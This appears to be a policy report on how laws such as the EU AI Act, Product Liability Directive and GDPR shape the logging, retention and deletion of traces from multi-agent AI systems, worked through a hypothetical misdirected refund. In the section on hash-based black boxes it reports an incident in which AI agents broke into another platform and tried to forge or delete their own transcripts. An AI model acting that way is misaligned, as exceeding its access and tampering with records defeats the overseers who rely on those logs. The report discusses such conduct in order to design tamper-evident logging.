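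- The EU's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It receives their serious-incident reports and can order the operator to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance.

The power to order retention could greatly help an investigator, since it can stop a company from deleting traces when the six months end.

### The refund run under the Act

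The Act probably does not require the retailer or the payment firm to log any of the eight steps in the refund run, because returning money to a customer is not one of the uses in Annex III and an agent that handles refunds is not a safety component of a product. A single misdirected payment of 420 euros is also unlikely to count as serious harm to property.

Suppose, however, that the retailer's agents did form a high-risk system. If the retailer had built the system for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer and would have to meet both sets of duties. Article 12 wouldn't settle which steps to log, because it describes purposes instead of events. The answer depends on whether the log only has to reveal that something is going wrong or also has to show why:

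| Steps | Enough to notice the problem | Enough to find its origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2: request and lookup instruction | The time and the customer | The text of both messages |
| 3–4: memory read and reply | Possibly nothing | The entry returned, its age, and the reference in the reply |
| 5: payment instruction | The amount and reference | Also the full input to the orchestrator's model |
| 6–7: transfer and "success" | The result that the retailer received | Also the payment firm's account lookup and transfer call |
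| 8: checker's finding | The finding | The finding, linked to the run |

The Act would require the payment firm's agent to keep its own logs only if it were also part of a high-risk system. Otherwise, the retailer would have to get the record of the account lookup through its written agreement with the firm. That agreement has to cover only what the retailer needs to comply with the Act, so its scope also depends on the high-risk classification.

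The minimum retention period could also be too short. If a program wrote the stale reference to memory in January and the refund failed in September, a retailer that deleted logs after six months would have a record of the refund but not of the write. Because the period must suit the system's purpose, a regulator might well expect longer retention for a system that relies on old memory entries.

### Must the log be good enough to find the cause?

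The Act arguably already requires logs good enough for attribution. Article 12 calls for "traceability of the functioning" of the system at a level appropriate to its purpose. If several agents work together to send money, tracing how the system functioned plausibly includes finding out which agent chose the recipient.

The articles that Article 12 refers to strengthen this argument. Under Article 72, monitoring after sale must include, where relevant, "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". A provider can hardly analyse how agents interact if its log omits their messages. Article 73 also calls for an investigation that preserves evidence of the causes, which would be of little use if the log never recorded that evidence.

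The narrower reading starts from the stated purposes. The system must be able to record events "relevant for" identifying risky situations, and a log that shows repeated payments to the wrong people identifies one. The other purposes concern monitoring, and none mentions finding a cause. Article 12 does not refer to Article 73. It does refer to Article 26(5), which requires deployers to report serious incidents, but they can report an incident without explaining it.

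The list for biometric systems also supports the narrower reading, because it shows that the legislators specified what a log must contain when they wanted particular information. They could have required the messages between components or the inputs to each decision, but didn't. Zhao and colleagues similarly note in their work on auditable claims that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

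The wording "technically allow" may weaken the duty further. A provider could build a system that can store message text but has content capture turned off by default. Articles 19 and 26(6) require companies to keep the logs the system generates, not to turn on every kind of log it could generate. The provider could close this gap by requiring content capture in its instructions for use, which deployers of high-risk systems must follow.

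The narrower reading seems closer to the text, at least as a legal minimum. The broader reading is stronger for systems in which interaction between agents is a known risk. A court or regulator could adopt it, and a provider that expects to investigate incidents has good reason to follow it anyway.

The choice matters because, on the narrower reading, a log like Zhu and Pu's metadata view might well comply with Article 12. That view revealed nearly every failure but almost never showed where the failure began.

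### Standards and guidance on log contents

Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Companies that follow a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally recognized for this purpose, are presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The two drafts that deal with logging are ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight.

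Both were still under development in December 2025, according to Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025). In July 2026, the European Union cited delays in preparing standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

AESIA's non-binding guide lists common log contents, including the model's version and settings, the input data and its source, the outputs, and links to related records. This list is fairly close to what an investigator would want. The guide's example log for an AI system that delivers insulin contains the dose and the patient's blood glucose before and after it, so it records the effect as well as the action.

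AESIA leaves each organization to decide what to log. The organization starts from its list of risks and the measures that reduce them, and decides for each measure whether it needs a record as evidence. A log designed this way is likely to be weakest for failures that nobody foresaw. In the variant of the refund run where the orchestrator must confirm who owns the reference, the retailer would probably log the result of that check. In the original run, nobody had thought of the check, so there would be no result to log.

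A working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, is also drafting rules for agents' audit records. Zhao and colleagues examined its draft, AIMS, which requires tamper-evident records that let someone reconstruct an agent's behaviour and authority afterwards. The draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. For the refund run, a record with only those fields could show that the orchestrator had requested a payment but not which reference it had used. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

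### What incident investigators need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies which records are needed by considering what an incident investigation has to establish. It divides the possible causes of an incident into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data. Contextual factors come from the agent's surroundings, such as hidden instructions in a web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request.

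If the lookup agent's model received only the stale reference, the cause was mainly contextual. If the model received both references and picked the wrong one, it made a cognitive error. An investigator can use the model's full input to determine which happened, but Article 12 doesn't expressly require anyone to log that input.

To find out which factors contributed, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the agent's tools. The Act covers these unevenly:

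| What investigators need | Closest duty in the Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Which events to log, and whether to store prompts, reasoning and tool results |
| System documentation and access | Articles 21 and 74 | Whether the exact version that failed can still run |
| Information about tools | Written agreements with suppliers under Article 25 | Whether the supplier keeps a record of each call |

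Ezell and colleagues also point out that existing incident reports rely largely on public information, which leaves out sensitive evidence such as an agent's reasoning or browsing history. The Act is better here because authorities can request non-public logs and must keep them confidential. But this helps only with high-risk systems. If a general-purpose agent outside that category deletes a customer's files, these articles don't require anyone to have logged how it happened.

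## Other legal duties to keep, disclose and delete records

Other laws affect which records of an agent failure exist and who can see them. Financial and safety rules require companies to keep certain records, courts can order companies to disclose their logs, and data protection law limits how much companies keep and for how long.

### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product. Its explanatory recitals confirm that this includes AI systems and cloud software. A substantially changed product counts as new, so an agent launched in 2025 could come under the directive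 after a large enough update.

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law. In September 2026, Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) counted only three that had done so: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's new law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December.

The Directive probably doesn't cover the refund run. It compensates people for injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data that they don't use professionally. It excludes pure economic loss, which probably includes the misdirected 420 euros. The customer would have to rely on the contract with the retailer or on other national law.

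Suppose instead that the retailer prints photos and stores its customers' albums. Ana asks for a refund and the deletion of her album. The lookup agent returns a stale reference that now belongs to Ben, and the orchestrator deletes Ben's family photos, which have no backup. Ben could claim for this loss, including the cost of trying to recover the photos. The retailer would count as the manufacturer even if it built the agents only for its own use. Under the Directive, the case could go like this:

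1. Ben sues and presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, such as proof that the album existed and disappeared without a request from Ben.
2. At Ben's request, the court orders the retailer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
3. The retailer may have to compile a new document from its logs, and the court can require a form that is easy to understand.
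4. If the retailer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective. Ben must still show that the defect caused the loss, but the court presumes this too if the damage is typical of such a defect.
5. The retailer can try to rebut either presumption.

The consequences of a missing log depend on why it is missing:

| Why Ben can't get the log | Likely consequence |
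|---|---|
| The retailer has it but withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
| The law required the system to be able to log, but it couldn't | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to protect against this kind of damage |
| The retailer deleted it after 14 days, before Ben complained | No automatic presumption, since the log is no longer at the retailer's disposal |
| The retailer never turned on content capture, and no law required it | No automatic presumption |
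| Only a separate storage company has it | National law decides, because the Directive doesn't regulate disclosure by third parties |

The second row wouldn't help Ben, because an agent that manages photo albums is unlikely to be high-risk under the AI Act. Ben has another option in the third and fourth rows. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if Ben shows that they are likely and faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. To establish these difficulties, Ben wouldn't have to explain how the AI system works. Lanphear and colleagues report that Finland and Sweden left out the word "excessive" in their draft laws, which may make the presumption easier to obtain there.

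On this reading, a company that never kept a log is in a better position than one that withholds it. That gives companies a poor incentive to avoid keeping logs, but deleting everything would still be risky because the retailer may need its log to rebut a presumption. National courts may also penalize a company that destroys evidence once it expects a claim.

The retailer also has more reason than Ben to find the origin step. If a supplier's defective component contributed to the loss, Ben can claim the full amount from either company, but the one that pays would need evidence to recover money from the other. Ben generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, which is much longer than most agent traces last.

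The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability. According to cep, a European policy think tank, it would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI even for a potential claimant who had not yet sued. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 and that in October 2026 the European Parliament split over reviving it.

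### Rules that name the data

Vehicle rules specify what a record must contain in much more detail than the AI Act does. A car's event data recorder stores readings from just before and during a crash. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, lists 15 items that every recorder must store, including speed, braking and the driver's seat-belt status. It specifies the period that the pre-crash readings must cover and the number of readings per second. One of the 15 items shows whether the recorder finished writing the file, so an investigator can recognize a record that was cut off.

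The 2006 rules required recorders to store five seconds of pre-crash data, with two readings per second. Later research found that five seconds was often too short to capture critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or where a car left the road. The new requirement is 20 seconds, with ten readings per second. At 100 km/h, this extends the record from the last 139 metres before the crash to the last 556 metres, and reduces the distance between readings from about 14 metres to about 3 metres.

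This example also shows how slowly a fixed list can change. Most manufacturers must meet the new requirement in a quarter of their vehicles from September 2028 and in all of them from September 2031, 25 years after the original rule. Suppliers objected that longer recordings need more memory and backup power. NHTSA estimates that the latest delay will save the industry $35.5 million to $89.8 million. The rule applies only to vehicles that have a recorder, and a manufacturers' association warned that the earlier deadline might have led some companies to disable their recorders.

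A UN regulation on automated driving, adopted in June 2026, requires vehicles to have a data storage system, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarizes UN recommendations that these systems record measurements around a collision and time-stamped events, such as when someone turns automated driving on or off and when the driving system falls back to a safer state. TRL, a transport research organization, explains that such records can show whether the automated system was in control during an incident. Neither the US rule nor the UN regulation covers software agents like the retailer's.

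A comparable list for refund agents might require the memory entry with its version, the reference that the lookup agent returned, the reference in the payment instruction, and the account that received the money. These items would distinguish run A, where the lookup agent returned the stale reference, from run B, where the orchestrator took it from an old order. An auditor could also check automatically that every log contained them.

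But the list would be less useful for explaining run B, because it would show that the orchestrator had replaced the right reference but not that the wrong one came from the old order in its context. Agents also change faster than cars, and a list from early 2023 would probably have had no field for a model's reasoning effort.

A crash recorder can also hold recent readings in temporary memory and save them permanently only when it detects a crash. The refund run has no such trigger, because every step reports success until the checker finds the error. The retailer therefore has to keep the records of apparently successful refunds for as long as customers might reasonably take to complain.

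### General retention rules

Financial rules often describe a broad class of records and how long to keep them. Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires securities brokers to keep communications about their business for at least three years. EU anti-money-laundering law requires payment firms to keep the records needed to identify a transaction until five years after the customer relationship ends. They must then generally delete the personal data.

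Broad wording doesn't need updating whenever the technology changes. A message from a broker's agent to a customer is probably a business communication, like an employee's email. It is less clear whether an instruction from one of the broker's agents to another is also a business communication. In the refund run, the payment firm would have to keep a record of the transfer, but probably not the prompt that led its agent to make it.

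Some recent rules from the United States and China also affect AI logs:

- **California.** Employment regulations in force since 1 October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated-decision systems for four years. This includes data that such a system uses or produces. An agent that ranks job applicants would be covered, but one that handles refunds would not.
- **China, labelling.** Rules in force since 1 September 2025 let a provider supply AI-generated content without a visible label if a user asks for it. The provider must then keep logs of who received the content for at least six months. The rules can apply to text or images from an agent, but they don't require a log of its tool calls.
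- **China, cybersecurity.** The Cybersecurity Law, amended from 1 January 2026, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This is broad enough to include many companies that run agents. However, a network log could show that a retailer had contacted a payment firm without showing which reference it sent.

### Limits under data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most traces of the refund run, since they contain customers' names, messages and payment details. The Product Liability Directive leaves it fully in force. Four of its rules matter most for agent logs:

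| GDPR rule | Effect on the refund trace |
|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | The retailer can't freely reuse a trace it collected for investigating failures, for example to build marketing profiles |
| Data minimization | The trace may contain only the personal data necessary for its purpose |
| Storage limitation | The retailer must delete or anonymize the data when it no longer needs it for that purpose |
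| Right to erasure | Ana can ask for earlier deletion on certain grounds, for instance if the data is no longer necessary |

These rules don't prohibit detailed logs. Data must also be "adequate" for its purpose, and a log that leaves out the reference is arguably inadequate for investigating wrong payments. The right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. If Ben received Ana's refund and asked the payment firm to erase the record, the firm could probably refuse on both grounds.

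It is harder to decide how long to keep records of the thousands of ordinary refunds that nobody has complained about. A retention period based on how long customers usually take to report a wrong payment would be easier to justify than one based on the chance that any record might be needed for a future claim. A company could use the chance of a future claim to justify keeping everything for ten years.

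### Trade secrets and zero-retention contracts

A trace can also contain trade secrets, such as instructions a company spent months refining. Under the Product Liability Directive, a trade secret doesn't automatically exempt evidence from disclosure. The court has to weigh the company's interest in secrecy, and it can limit who reads the documents or attends the hearing, or allow access only to a redacted copy. Limiting the readers keeps the evidence complete for those who have access, whereas redaction could remove the instruction that explains the failure. In the photo example, a court could let an independent expert read the orchestrator's full instructions and give Ben only the relevant passage.

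With a hosted model, the available evidence may also depend on the contract. Some providers offer zero data retention, which means they don't store a customer's prompts and replies after answering. This greatly reduces what can leak from the provider, but it also removes a possible second copy of the evidence. Dai and colleagues could check their ledger against OpenAI's stored copies of the model calls, which would be impossible under zero retention. If the retailer's own log were missing or false, the provider would have no stored prompts or replies to disclose.

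### The argument against recording everything

The case against recording every prompt, message and tool result has five premises:

1. A complete record contains a great deal of personal and confidential information.
2. Almost none of it will ever help to explain a failure.
3. Stored records can leak, and a larger store can do more harm.
4. Companies should keep sensitive data only if they need it.
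5. A narrower record would explain failures nearly as well.

If all five are true, companies should keep the narrower record.

The first premise is hard to dispute for agents that deal with customers. The second is also true of the retailer, which makes about three wrong payments in 30,000 refunds a month. But the retailer doesn't know which payments will be wrong when it decides what to record, so the rarity of failures is a better argument for deleting records early than for recording less.

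Stored logs can leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found an unprotected database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek, with more than a million log lines that included chat histories and secret keys. A shorter retention period reduces how much a leak exposes. A leak could expose about 180,000 refunds if the retailer keeps full traces for six months, but only about 14,000 if it keeps them for 14 days.

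The fourth premise is close to a legal requirement where the GDPR applies. The fifth is the weakest. Zhu and Pu's tests showed that a record without content can reveal a failure but give almost no indication of its origin. A narrower record works only if the company knows in advance which content matters. For wrong payments, the references and their sources would provide much of what an investigator needs. For a misleading summary or a bad plan, the investigator would probably need the full text.

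The argument therefore succeeds against keeping everything indefinitely, but it is much less convincing against keeping full text briefly or a few well-chosen fields for longer.

### Ways to keep less without losing the cause

#### Hashes outside, content inside

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes keeping sensitive content in the company's own controlled storage and depositing only its hashes with an outside service. The company would individually record high-impact events, such as approvals and calls to outside tools, and group routine ones. The paper's motivating example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators found that agents had tried to forge, edit or delete parts of the transcripts. Hashes held outside the company would have exposed changes to anything the system had already recorded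 and deposited.

This doesn't make attribution harder as long as the company keeps the content, which it can also encrypt. Once the content is gone, a hash is only useful for checking a copy that someone else produces. Brömme describes a design but doesn't test it.

Hashing individual fields could preserve more evidence. Suppose the retailer puts the reference in the lookup agent's reply and the reference in the payment instruction into a standard format, then hashes each separately. The two hashes would match in run A and differ in run B, so an investigator could tell the runs apart without seeing either reference. But the hashes wouldn't show where the orchestrator found the stale reference in run B, and the retailer would have to choose the fields before the failure.

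Ordinary hashes of such short values would also be easy to reverse. An eight-digit reference has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all in seconds or minutes. To prevent this, the retailer would need to include a secret key in the calculation. Even then, the hashes could count as personal data while the retailer can link them to a customer.

#### Erasing content but keeping the chain

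A company can also encrypt each record with a separate key and destroy that key when it has to delete the record. This makes every copy unreadable, including those in backups. The hash chain still verifies afterwards if it covers the encrypted text or a hash of the content.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) uses a related method in a gateway that decides whether to allow an agent's tool calls. Kodathala calls it crypto-erasure, but the procedure described clears the encrypted content from old entries instead of destroying a separate key for each entry. The entries remain, and the system adds the deletion to the chain as a new event. The chain still verifies because its hashes cover the decisions and short codes computed from the content, not the encrypted text. The gateway encrypts the content under one master key, so an old backup might remain readable unless the company clears it too.

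The method removes most of the evidence needed for attribution. After erasure, the log could show that the gateway had allowed a payment at 14:05, but not which reference the lookup agent had returned. The intact chain would prove only that nobody had secretly altered the remaining entries. As with the other hashes, someone might also recover short values from the codes left behind by testing every possibility.

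Shared records complicate both methods. The photo trace contains data about both Ana and Ben, so if one key encrypts the whole run, destroying it at Ana's request would also make Ben's evidence unreadable. Separate keys for each person would help, except where one message mentions both.

#### Tiered access

The retailer could store complete traces but let most engineers see only times, statuses and tool names. An investigator would need approval to read the text. This method hinders attribution the least because it keeps all the evidence.

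It also does the least to reduce the amount of stored data. An intruder who obtains an administrator's account could still read everything, and the GDPR's storage limit still applies. An engineer who sees only the restricted view may also conclude that the payment agent caused the error and never ask for the text that would point to the lookup agent. Wrong payments should therefore automatically trigger a request for full access.

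#### Short retention with a hold

A company can also delete traces after a short period and suspend deletion of the relevant records if someone reports an incident.

The method fails when a customer complains after the traces have been deleted. Suppose the retailer keeps traces for 30 days and customers report 80% of wrong payments within that time. With 36 wrong payments a year, it would lose the traces of about seven before anyone reported them. It would also lose records of months-old writes to memory, unless it kept a small history of them for longer than the traces.

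A hold can also be too broad. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended that September. The company said the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention agreements. For the refund run, a hold could be limited to the two customers' traces, the memory entry's history and the software versions in use that day.

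The retailer's hold wouldn't stop the payment firm from deleting its own records. Their contract would have to require each company to preserve the matching records as soon as the other reports an incident.
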